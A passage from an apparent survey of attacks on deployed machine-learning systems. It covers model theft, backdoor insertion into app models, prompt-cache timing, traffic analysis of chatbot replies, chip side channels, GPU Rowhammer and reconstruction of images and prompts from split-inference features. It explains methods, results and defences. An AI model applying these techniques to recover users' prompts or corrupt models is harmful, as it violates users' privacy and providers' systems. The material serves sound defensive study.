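Google describes extraction as a problem for developers that does not usually put average users at risk, because it does not threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the service. That is reasonable if the thief wants to build a rival chatbot, but less reassuring if they want to fool the original model, because a copy lets them search for adversarial examples without query limits or monitoring.

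An attacker can fool a model using an inexact copy of it. In one study in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, attackers trained a substitute on an app's inputs and outputs and used it to design adversarial examples, which fooled the models in ten real apps 66.60% of the time on average. Other attackers identified the public model that a developer had started from and used that as the substitute. This succeeded more than 70% of the time in one study and more than three times as often as blind attacks in another.

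Those attacks all targeted the models inside the apps. An attacker with a doorbell might instead want to fool a related model in the cloud. The experiments on transfer between image models give some idea of how well that would work. Zhang and colleagues' images did less than a third as much damage to independent networks as to the model they were made on. Chen and colleagues' noise did far more damage to a separate model with the same type of encoder than to one with a different type. Neither experiment targeted a commercial cloud service, which might resize or compress the images and so weaken the attack.

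A thief can also alter the copy and pass it on. DeepPayload, an attack from 2021, inserts a backdoor into a compiled model without retraining it or using training data. It worked on 54 of 116 Android apps. The attacker then has to get people to install the altered app, for example through an unofficial app store.

Few defences would help once someone has copied the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about half of the defence papers they reviewed tried to prevent theft, while none addressed adversarial attacks, which made up about a third of the attack papers. The doorbell's maker can assume that someone will copy the model on the device and reduce the damage by using a different type of encoder for any more important cloud model. It can also test that cloud model against adversarial images made using the doorbell's model.

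## Side channels and hardware faults in data centres and on devices

An attacker who cannot open a model's file or decrypt its traffic can still measure how the model runs. In a data centre, the attacker may be another customer sharing the same machine, or someone who carries the traffic and can time it and count its bytes. On a device, the attacker can hold a probe against the chip. In either place, an attacker who gets close enough to the hardware may also be able to cause errors in its calculations.

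### Timing a shared prompt cache

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first word of its reply. In almost all chat models, the calculations for each token depend only on the tokens before it. The provider can therefore store the calculations for the opening of one prompt and reuse them for another that begins with the same text, so the second reply starts sooner. This is called prompt caching. If customers share the cache, a fast reply shows that someone else recently sent the same opening.

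In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 of these times with 250 times for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. No test cost more than $8.44.

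An attacker cannot easily read an unknown prompt this way. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more but was no better than chance for very short ones. Gu and colleagues could not reliably tell whether one additional token was in the cache, so they could not guess a prompt word by word. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess in the cache.

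The attacker therefore needs a long guess that is right from the first word. Suppose a clinic's software sends a patient's name followed by a standard 1,000-token questionnaire. An attacker who knows the questionnaire could test one name at a time, because a wrong name breaks the match at the start. If the name came after the questionnaire, every patient's prompt would begin with the same 1,000 tokens, and the test would reveal only that someone had used the questionnaire.

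The provider can stop this by giving each customer a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep most of the speed advantage, since unrelated customers rarely send prompts with the same long opening. The provider could instead delay cached replies until they take as long as new ones, which would still save computation but wouldn't give customers faster replies. After the researchers contacted them, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. Caches shared within an organisation can still reveal one employee's prompts to another.

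### Recognising a topic in encrypted traffic

Chat services usually send a reply in small pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length:

encrypted size = original size + C

C is the same for every piece. If C is 30 bytes, packets of 33, 38 and 32 bytes contain 3, 8 and 2 bytes of text. An internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's wireless network can record these sizes and the time between packets.

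In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, used packet sizes and timings to recognise what people were asking about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the resulting packet sizes and timings, then tested them on versions of the question that were not in the training data.

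The classifiers' scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing in this test. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes were usually enough, while classifiers that used only timings averaged about 70%.

In practice, very few conversations would concern the topic an attacker is looking for. McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well the attack would work with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they report that an attacker who accepted catching only 5% to 20% of the target conversations would get no false alarms.

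This estimate is weaker than it sounds, because the results suggest that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm among 2,343 conversations equals about 4.3 among 10,000. If there were one target conversation per 10,000, an attacker who caught half the targets would have 0.5 correct alarms for every 4.3 false ones. That is a precision of 10.5%, exactly the figure reported for four of the models. A precision of 100% therefore means there were no false alarms among about 2,300 conversations, a much smaller sample than the traffic the test is supposed to represent.

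The researchers tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, with these results:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding added to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, but sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. However, the classifiers still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, so providers have to test their own services. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, but they found that more training data improved their classifiers.

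They began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never answered.

A model that runs entirely on a phone sends no reply over the network, so this attack does not apply to it.

### Sharing a processor with a stranger

Cloud providers can also let several customers share one processor. The customers compete for its caches and memory, so each can learn something about the others from delays in its own work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Adiletta and Sunar on the table in which a language model looks up each token. The attackers recovered up to 40% of English text by checking which parts of the table had recently entered a shared processor cache.

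Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computation for large models. *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* (Potluri and Koushanfar) points out that an attacker may share a cloud GPU with the victim. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) explains that customers take turns of 250 milliseconds by default, and that one customer's data can stay in memory during another's turn. A widely used memory manager also hands freed memory to the next program that requests it. Unless the memory is erased first, that program could read what the last one left, such as part of a prompt. Erasing memory before reuse prevents this but requires extra memory writes.

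A provider can go further and separate the customers. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU's memory between them, and its confidential computing mode gives one customer the whole GPU. Exclusive hardware is expensive for part-time users. For example, a customer who keeps a GPU busy for a fifth of the day pays for five times the computation they need.

### How a chip's emissions reveal its arithmetic

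On a device, the attacker can measure the chip directly. A processor stores each intermediate result in a register, a row of switches that hold bits. Changing a bit takes a little energy and produces a small electromagnetic pulse. The pulse is stronger when more bits change at once.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by inputs of 1, 3 and 5, which the attacker knows, and stores each result in a register that is first reset to 0. If the weight is 5, the results are 5, 15 and 25 (00101, 01111 and 11001 in binary), so 2, 4 and 3 bits change. If the weight is 3, the results are 3, 9 and 15, so 2, 2 and 4 bits change. Pulses with relative strengths of 2, 4 and 3 therefore point to a weight of 5 rather than 3.

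They would also fit a weight of 10, because doubling a number only shifts its bits to the left. The next calculation can distinguish 5 from 10, because a neural network adds up many products one after another. The register no longer starts at 0, so the two weights change it differently.

Real measurements contain far more noise than signal, so the attacker repeats them with many inputs. For each possible weight, they calculate how many bits should have changed each time (h) and compare this with the measured emissions (t):

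r = cov(h, t) / (σ_h · σ_t)

Here r is the correlation, cov is the covariance, and σ is the standard deviation. The right guess should have the highest correlation. With n measurements, the correlations of wrong guesses scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For the right guess's correlation to be four standard deviations above 0, the attacker needs about 16/r² measurements. That is 160,000 measurements if the true correlation is 0.01, and four million if it is 0.002.

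The method works because the chip adds the products step by step, so at each step the attacker already knows the earlier weights and has to guess only one or a few new ones. An attacker who could measure only the final sum would have to guess all its weights together.

### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

Batina and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in 2019 with CSI-NN. They measured the power use and electromagnetic emissions of an ARM Cortex-M microcontroller, a small chip common in household devices, to work out the structure of the network running on it. Such chips do one calculation at a time, so their emissions are fairly easy to interpret, whereas AI accelerators do many at once and their emissions overlap.

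The structure of a network is easier to recover than its weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. They identified each layer's type, size and settings such as its activation function, and tested the method on models including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50. NC State reports an accuracy of 99.91%. Attacks that recover weights usually need the structure first, though the structure alone doesn't give the attacker a working copy of the model.

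In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the heatsink, placed a probe beside the chip and recorded its emissions with a fast laboratory oscilloscope. They used a second device of the same type to find out when each weight affects the signal. On the Jetson Nano, recording took ten days and aligning the recordings took another one or two. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) puts the number of recordings at about 15 million.

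The attack then took about six minutes for each 16-bit weight because the computer had to test more than 35,000 possible values. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years, although many computers could share the work. Horvath and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on parts of the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, needed far fewer measurements on the Orin Nano. They attacked its Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers and do most of the work in modern models. One instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs, so they predicted the combined emission:

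P = Σ D(s_i, s_i′), for i = 1 to 16

The function D counts the bits that change when a new sum s_i′ replaces the old sum s_i. *BarraCUDA* had modelled only one of these parallel calculations and treated the rest as noise. The new method recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small test network. The researchers report an average of 300,000 measurements in one place and 100,000 in another. Combining data from three moments when the chip used the same weight reduced the number to about 10,000 in one example.

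Other attacks recover the user's data instead of the model. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered the Edge TPU's inputs from its emissions. Alhalawani and colleagues recovered words that a language model was writing on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They recorded the chip while the model's last layer multiplied its matrix W by the final representation h, a vector of 2,048 numbers. They then used a neural network to estimate h from the recording and multiplied the estimate by W, which is public, to get a score for every token.

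| Study | Chip | What the attacker recovered | Measurements | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Weights and biases in convolutional layers | Up to 20 million | Close-range probe and oscilloscope |
| *Kraken*, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights in one layer | About 10,000 to 300,000 | Close-range probe, amplifier and oscilloscope |
| *Kraken*, at one metre | GeForce RTX 4090 | Likely values of a few weights | 2 million | Antenna and software-defined radio |
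| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Words in the reply and the general meaning of the prompt | 120,750 to prepare for 50 words | Close-range probe and oscilloscope |

In the last of these studies, the attacker identified the right word 97.2% of the time when it was one of 50 keywords, such as "cancer" or "depression", used in training. For words outside the training data, the right token was among the 100 most likely in 67% of cases. This narrows a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens to a shortlist, but doesn't give the attacker readable text.

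The test conditions also made the attack easier. In the main test, the model always answered the same short prompt, with the keyword as the second word. The researchers fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal from the board to mark the right moment in each recording. Recovering words from an ordinary conversation would probably be harder.

At one metre, the antenna picked up emissions from a desktop GPU through a pane of glass, but the researchers assumed the attacker already knew seven of every eight weights. Out of 5,106 possible values for the eighth, the right one ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They say this attack is not yet practical.

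They also point out that an attacker may not need all of a model's weights. If a developer has customised a public language model with a small adapter, only the adapter is secret. However, unlike in the close-range test, attackers cannot freely choose the inputs to the multiplication, because a language model's first layer receives each token of users' text as a fixed list of numbers.

### Masking, shuffling and shielding

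Masking makes each measurement depend on a random number. Instead of multiplying an input x by a weight w, the chip chooses a new random number r each time and calculates:

x · w = x · (w + r) − x · r

Neither product alone reveals w. The chip has to generate a random number and do two multiplications instead of one. Activation functions require even more computation, because the chip cannot simply apply them to the two parts separately. Masking makes attacks harder, but an attacker can still combine measurements of both parts. Cryptographers call this a higher-order attack, and *Kraken* took its method of combining moments from such attacks.

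Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order. If a weight can be used at any of 32 moments, the correlation at each moment falls to about 1/32 of its original value, and an attacker who uses only one moment needs about 1,000 times as many measurements. An attacker who adds the 32 moments together needs only about 32 times as many, because the sum contains the full signal with 32 times the noise variance. An attack that took 100,000 measurements would then take 3.2 million, still fewer than the maximum in *BarraCUDA*. Shuffling also slows the chip, because GPUs are fastest when they read memory in a regular order.

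Metal shielding would stop an antenna at a distance but not someone who opens the case, which a thief can do with a doorbell. NVIDIA responded to *BarraCUDA* by advising users to prevent physical access, which is hard to do for a doorbell because it has to be mounted on an outside wall. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs, so device makers may not always have to wait for a new chip.

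### What one wrong bit can do

Attackers can also change the numbers in a computer's memory. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction m:

value = (−1)^s · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes 01110 to 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Any sum that includes this weight then depends almost entirely on it, and the error spreads through the later layers.

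In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar caused such errors in five image classifiers. Changing one exponent bit cut the accuracy of ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%, slightly worse than guessing among its 1,000 classes. Changing a bit of the fraction reduced the accuracy of the five models by at most 0.08 percentage points. The attackers couldn't choose exactly which weight to damage, but after eight random attempts the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average.

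Compressed models should be less sensitive to bit errors. If a device stores 0.5 as the 8-bit integer 64, changing the first bit turns it into −64, or −0.5. This error is large for one weight but cannot outweigh thousands of others. However, the scale factor stored with each compressed block is usually a floating-point number, and an error there could damage the whole block.

Sharing an encoder can also spread the damage from a wrong bit to more tasks. If the doorbell has three separate models, one wrong bit can ruin person detection but leave face recognition and label reading unchanged, whereas the same error in a shared encoder reaches all three heads.

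### Rowhammer on graphics memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in long rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly drains a little charge from the rows next to it. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker reads a row often enough to change a bit in a neighbouring row before the chip refreshes its cells. The attacker never writes to the victim's memory and only has to run a program that reads nearby rows.

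Researchers had known for more than a decade that repeatedly reading a row of ordinary computer memory can change stored bits. *GPUHammer* was the first paper to demonstrate this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Bits began to change after one row was read about 12,300 times within a refresh period. The researchers found only eight vulnerable bits in the four sections of memory they tested.

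A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found many more. Chips have a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of frequently read rows, and attackers get around it by reading decoy rows as well. Earlier attacks on GPUs read the decoys as often as the rows that did the damage. *GPUThor* concentrates on the damaging rows. With error correction switched off, the attacks changed this many bits:

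| Attack | NVIDIA GPU | Changed bits per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

Lin and colleagues report an improvement of 500 to 23,500 times, but those figures come from comparing results on the A5000 with earlier results on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor changed about 150 times as many bits as GDDRHammer and about 7,200 times as many as GPUHammer.

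### Why error correction stopped being enough

NVIDIA has mainly advised switching on error-correcting code (ECC) memory to protect against Rowhammer. On these GPUs, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one wrong bit in those 16 bytes and to detect two. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the *GPUHammer* tests.

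ECC stopped the earlier attacks because two errors almost never fell in the same 16 bytes. If n errors land at random among N blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about:

n² / (2N)

One section of the A6000's memory has about 8.4 million blocks. GPUHammer caused an average of two errors per section, which gives an expected 0.0000002 or so pairs of errors in the same block. GPUThor's 14,311 errors give about 12 pairs, close to the average of 13 that Lin and colleagues found. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of errors, ECC went from almost complete protection to regular failure in a year.

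With ECC switched on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour of attack. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and required a reset. If a cloud provider needs 18 minutes to recover each time, the GPU is unavailable for about 23% of the day. Within 18 hours, one section had its ninth such error, and the GPU reported a fault serious enough to qualify for replacement under warranty.

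ECC can also make an error worse. Lin and colleagues found one case, with ECC switched on, in which three bits in a block changed. The GPU treated this as a single-bit error, wrongly changed a fourth bit and continued with incorrect data. They also showed that an ordinary program could use these errors to take control of the host computer. Preparation took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

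Lin and colleagues found no changed bits in the newer GPUs they tested, or in those with GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory. High-bandwidth memory is common in the server GPUs that run large models, so the results apply mainly to workstation cards and the cloud services that rent them out. Those services may also limit how customers can protect themselves. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four GPUs, and the provider did not let them switch on ECC.

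Stronger error correction would need more memory and time. Providers can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which adds little overhead, but the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Dividing the memory between customers prevents one from damaging another's model, since their data no longer lie in neighbouring rows. This does not necessarily protect the host from a program that corrupts its own customer's part of the memory.

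An attacker can't run a Rowhammer program on a doorbell that runs only its maker's software without first breaking into it. After breaking in, the attacker could probably change the model directly.

### How many people one success exposes

One successful attack in a data centre can affect many people. If a GPU serves 1,000 households from one copy of a model, a damaged weight gives all of them wrong answers until the provider reloads the model. Someone who takes control of the host computer may be able to read every frame those households send. An internet provider that has trained a traffic classifier can apply it to all its subscribers. Prompt-cache timing attacks reveal less, since each correct guess shows only that someone sent a prompt with a particular opening.

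Measuring a device's emissions exposes only that device's users, so an attacker spying on 1,000 households would have to place 1,000 probes, and each household might notice. Recovering the model's parameters takes only one device, because doorbells of the same type usually contain the same parameters. An attacker can buy one, measure it for weeks at home, and use the recovered weights to design adversarial images for all the others. With a shared encoder, the attacker gains more, since the same measurements recover most of the model for all three tasks.

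As with a poisoned model, repair is easier in the cloud. A provider can protect every customer at once by separating its caches or padding its traffic, as OpenAI did about two months after the first warnings about Whisper Leak. A device maker can add masking or shuffling through a software update if the chip has enough spare processing time. Otherwise, doorbells that are already installed will keep leaking information until their owners replace them.

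## Reconstructing inputs from split inference

In split inference, a device such as a video doorbell runs the first part of a model and sends the results to a server, which runs the rest. These intermediate features, thousands of numbers for each frame, often contain enough information to reconstruct the picture, so an attacker who obtains them can see what the doorbell films without putting a probe next to its chip. Encrypting the connection protects the features from eavesdroppers but not from the server, which has to read them to finish the calculation.

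### Searching for a matching input

Write f_e for the encoder on the device and f_c for the layers on the server. The whole model is:

f = f_c ∘ f_e

The device calculates z = f_e(x) from the input x and sends z. An attacker who has z looks for an input x′ that would have produced the same features:

minimise ‖f_e(x′) − z‖² + λ · R(x′)

The first term measures the mismatch between the features. R penalizes unlikely images, such as ones full of random speckles, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

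Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.1, and the encoder sends their sum (1.0) and their difference (0.8). The attacker can add these two numbers and halve the result to get the first pixel, 0.9, then subtract it from the sum to get the second, 0.1. If the pixels are swapped, the difference is −0.8, which the usual activation function, ReLU, turns into 0. The attacker then knows only that the pixels add up to 1 and that the first is no brighter than the second. Both (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6) fit, so the attacker needs R to choose between them.

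There are three main ways to carry out the search. In one, an attacker who knows the encoder's parameters, such as a provider that trained it, can start with a grey image, calculate how the mismatch changes with each pixel, and adjust the pixels step by step.

An attacker who can only run the encoder can train an inverse network g on their own images x_j:

minimise Σ ‖g(f_e(x_j)) − x_j‖²

Someone could do this by buying the same doorbell and recording the features it sends. Once trained, g reconstructs each new frame in a single pass.

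The third method uses a generative model as a prior. The attacker trains a generator G on public photographs of faces, then searches over the generator's input w, rather than over pixels, for a face G(w) whose features match z. Every candidate is a plausible face, which helps when several different images match the features. However, a sharp reconstruction may contain details that come from the generator and were not in the original input.

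### Reconstructions from 2019 to 2025

*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) was the first systematic study of the problem. One target was a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between original and reconstructed images. Identical images score 1, and He and colleagues treat anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

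| What the attacker had | Cut after layer 1 | Cut after layer 4 | Cut after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder's parameters | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Queries to the encoder and similar images | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Queries to the encoder and random noise | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| No queries, but the training images and the encoder's structure | 0.910 | 0.175 | 0.042 |
| No queries, similar images, unknown structure | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

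In the last two rows, the attacker knew only the server's layers. The attacker trained a substitute encoder that gave correct answers when connected to those layers, then searched for images that matched its features. This worked much worse than querying the real encoder.

Keeping the parameters secret made little difference if the attacker could query the encoder and had similar images. Without such images, the attack still worked when the model was split after the first layer but failed when it was split after the fourth. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022) later disputed the idea that sending features instead of data protects privacy in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*.

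Generative priors have since made attacks on larger networks more accurate. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses StyleGAN2, a generator whose early blocks control the overall appearance of a face and whose later blocks control its details. The attack first finds a good input for the generator, then adjusts the output of each block in turn. A limit on each adjustment keeps the result close to realistic faces.

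The researchers measured success with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. At 20 dB, the typical pixel error is 10% of the full brightness range, and at 30 dB it is about 3%. They attacked ResNet-18 at three successively deeper cuts. The attacker knew all the parameters and had images of other people's faces from the same collection.

| Setting | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut |
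|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack at each cut | 29.3 dB | 25.5 dB | 20.8 dB |
| New attack | 33.1 dB | 27.4 dB | 21.8 dB |
| New attack, generator trained on a different face collection | 31.9 dB | 24.9 dB | 18.9 dB |
| New attack, encoder parameters unknown | 19.3 dB | 17.5 dB | 14.3 dB |

These images were only 64 pixels wide. With images 224 pixels wide, a deeper network and a generator trained on a different collection, the new attack reached 21.6, 19.5 and 16.0 dB. Qiu and colleagues say the attack's main limitation is its heavy computation, since it optimises each image over thousands of steps. This would be much less of an obstacle for someone interested in one visitor than for someone who wanted to watch every doorbell all day.

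### Why early cuts leak more

Each output of a convolutional layer depends on a small patch of the layer before it, so features from the first layer still follow the layout of the picture. In the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer has 64 filters and turns 3,072 colour values into as many as 65,536 features, which gives the attacker about 21 measurements for every unknown colour value.

Later layers discard information. ReLU sets negative values to zero, pooling replaces several neighbouring features with one, and training tends to make the network less sensitive to differences that do not affect the answer. A fully connected layer mixes features from the whole image and usually produces far fewer outputs than inputs. He et al. found that the quality of reconstructed images drops sharply at the first fully connected layer, and they recommend running at least one such layer on the device.

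This advice is hard to follow on a small device because the fully connected layers usually come last. The device would have to compute every convolutional layer first, leaving little computation for the server. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, used a more typical arrangement, with about 10% of the computation on the device. They found that moving the cut from the second convolutional layer to the third gave a better combination of accuracy and privacy. A doorbell maker that chooses the cut only for speed may therefore choose one that leaks most of the picture.

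### Which features are large

Designers often make features sparse to save bandwidth, so the device sends only the values and positions of the largest few per cent. Sending 5% of the features does not necessarily reveal much less about the image. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) found that the positions alone reveal almost as much as the positions and values together.

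They cut ResNet-18 after its second group of layers and trained an inverse network for each kind of transmission. For faces, they also tested whether a face recogniser, choosing from 211 people, could match each reconstruction to a different photograph of the same person. Random guessing would be right 0.47% of the time.

| What the device sent | Accuracy of the split model | SSIM | Correct person ranked first |
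|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 75.0% | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 74.0% | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Largest 5%, positions only | 63.0% | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Largest 5%, values at random positions | 20.0% | 0.290 | 1.1% |

Sending all the features takes 16 bits each. By the researchers' formula, sending only the largest 5% takes an average of about 1.1 bits per original feature, and sending only their positions takes about 0.29. Sending the largest 5% cuts the traffic by a factor of about 15 but reduces SSIM by only a tenth.

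The positions of the large features depend on the picture. For example, a feature that responds to dark vertical edges is large where the image contains one, so a list of large features amounts to a rough drawing of the face. Even when Hoefler and colleagues trained the inverse network on other people, so that it could not have memorised those in the test, it still led to the right person 20.8% of the time.

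The inverse network reconstructed faces from positions alone far better than optimisation with known parameters did, with an SSIM of 0.751 compared with 0.076. A developer who tested only the optimisation attack would have concluded that the positions were safe. On small photographs of ordinary objects, the inverse network beat the optimisation attack with only 100 training images, although it worked much better with 100,000.

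### Reconstructing prompts

A language model can also run partly on a phone. The phone looks up each token of the prompt in a table of embeddings, runs the first few blocks of the network, and sends the results to the server. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) shows that a server with the model's parameters can recover almost the entire prompt.

Trying every possible prompt would take far too long, so their attack, ActInv, treats the embeddings as continuous numbers:

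1. It fills every position in the prompt with a random embedding.
2. It adjusts all the embeddings together until the phone's part of the model would produce the features the server received.
3. It replaces each embedding with the nearest one in the table and reads off the token.

The last step makes text easier to recover exactly than an image, because a small error in an embedding disappears if the right token is still the nearest, while pixel errors remain in the reconstructed image. Fan and colleagues also cite a proof that different prompts almost always produce different features, so an exact match in features should identify the prompt.

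The tests covered ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models, with five blocks on the phone. On iCliniq, a collection of patient-doctor conversations, ActInv recovered 99.5% of the tokens sent to the largest Qwen3 model. The prompts averaged 112 tokens, so it missed fewer than one per prompt on average. The worst result was 92.1%, for the smallest Falcon3 model. In a comparison of attacks on Qwen3-8B, ActInv took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card.

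Running more blocks on the phone made the reconstructions less accurate, but only gradually. In a test where the phone also deleted half the features, 99.9% of the tokens in ActInv's reconstructions were correct with two blocks on the phone and 86.8% with seven.

For the smallest Qwen3 model, 96.8% of the reconstructed tokens were still correct at one level of random noise. Raising the noise tenfold, to the next level, reduced this to 4.1% but made the model's answers useless.

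Fan and colleagues' own defence, PriPert, deletes the features whose removal it estimates would most distort a reconstruction. With half the features deleted, it reduced the share of correctly reconstructed tokens to 49.4%, compared with 96.9% when the phone deleted the smallest features instead. They report only a small loss in answer quality, but in an example they give at this setting, the model misinterpreted a question about why some people enjoy being scared as a metaphor about divisions in society.

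PriPert was tested against ActInv, which uses optimisation. PriPert sends a sparse set of features, and the experiments on faces suggest that an inverse network might learn a lot from which features remain.

Some designs also keep the last layers on the phone so that the server does not produce the final text, but these are vulnerable too. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) presents an attack that reconstructs the prompt and the response from the features sent at both ends of the model. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) describes how an attacker who does not know the model's parameters can reconstruct pictures in users' prompts.

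### What an encoder learns without being asked

An attacker may not need to reconstruct the whole image. If the doorbell sends features so that the server can read a parcel label, the server could instead use them to identify the person holding the parcel. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the problem of trusting a server to make only the stated inferences.

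A shared encoder makes this easier, because its features have to serve every head, including the one for faces. A separate encoder for labels would not necessarily solve the problem. Song and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that networks trained for one simple task also learn to represent attributes the task does not require, which they call overlearning. In one test, they trained a network to classify faces as male or female, then trained a second classifier to identify the person from the first network's final representation. Among 500 people, the second classifier was right 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the most common person.

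Removing an attribute from the training data did not prevent overlearning. The researchers trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race. Their representations still revealed the race of new faces with about 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as when the training data included every race. Always guessing the most common race would have been right 42.52% of the time.

This is probably because the early layers learn general features, such as edges and shapes, that are useful for many tasks. The doorbell's label reader may therefore send information about faces unless its maker trains the encoder to remove it. That training is practical only if the label reader and the face head have separate encoders.

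It is less clear how much each additional task increases the leakage. In theory, the features must contain at least as much information as the answers. If there are 16 equally likely visitors and 1,024 equally likely labels, identifying the visitor takes 4 bits and reading the label takes 10. An unprotected encoder sends thousands of numbers, far more than either task needs, so adding a head may hardly change what an attacker can recover. The difference should be larger when a defence has removed everything the heads do not use.

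None of these studies measures how leakage changes with the number of tasks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the number of tasks may matter, because their attack had low PSNR scores on a version of CLIP, a model trained for general use. But the attack's SSIM scores were higher on CLIP than on the single-task network that took images of similar size (0.825 compared with 0.711 at the shallow cut). The two tests also used different photographs. A proper test would be to train the same encoder for one, two and three tasks, cut it at the same layer, and train a new inverse network against each version.

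### What noise can guarantee

Adding random noise to the features is one of the few defences with a mathematical guarantee. Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the features respond to small changes in the input. If the device adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the Fisher information matrix is:

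I = JᵀJ / σ²

J contains the rate at which each feature changes with each of the d input values. For an unbiased attacker, whose reconstructions are right on average, the mean squared error per input value has a lower limit:

error ≥ d / Tr(I)

Tr(I) is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose there is one pixel x and one feature, 3x plus noise with σ = 0.6. Then I = 9/0.36 = 25, and the squared error is at least 0.04, so the typical error is at least 0.2. Doubling σ would double this minimum.

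The limit does not apply to real attackers, because they use priors, which makes them biased. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who ignores the features and always answers 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. That is below a supposed limit of 1, although the attacker has learned nothing. Maeng and colleagues found that the measure still predicted how well biased attacks worked. At a limit of 10 or more, the biased attacks they tested could not recover recognisable images at any cut. These experiments do not guarantee protection, and they predate the attack by Qiu and colleagues.

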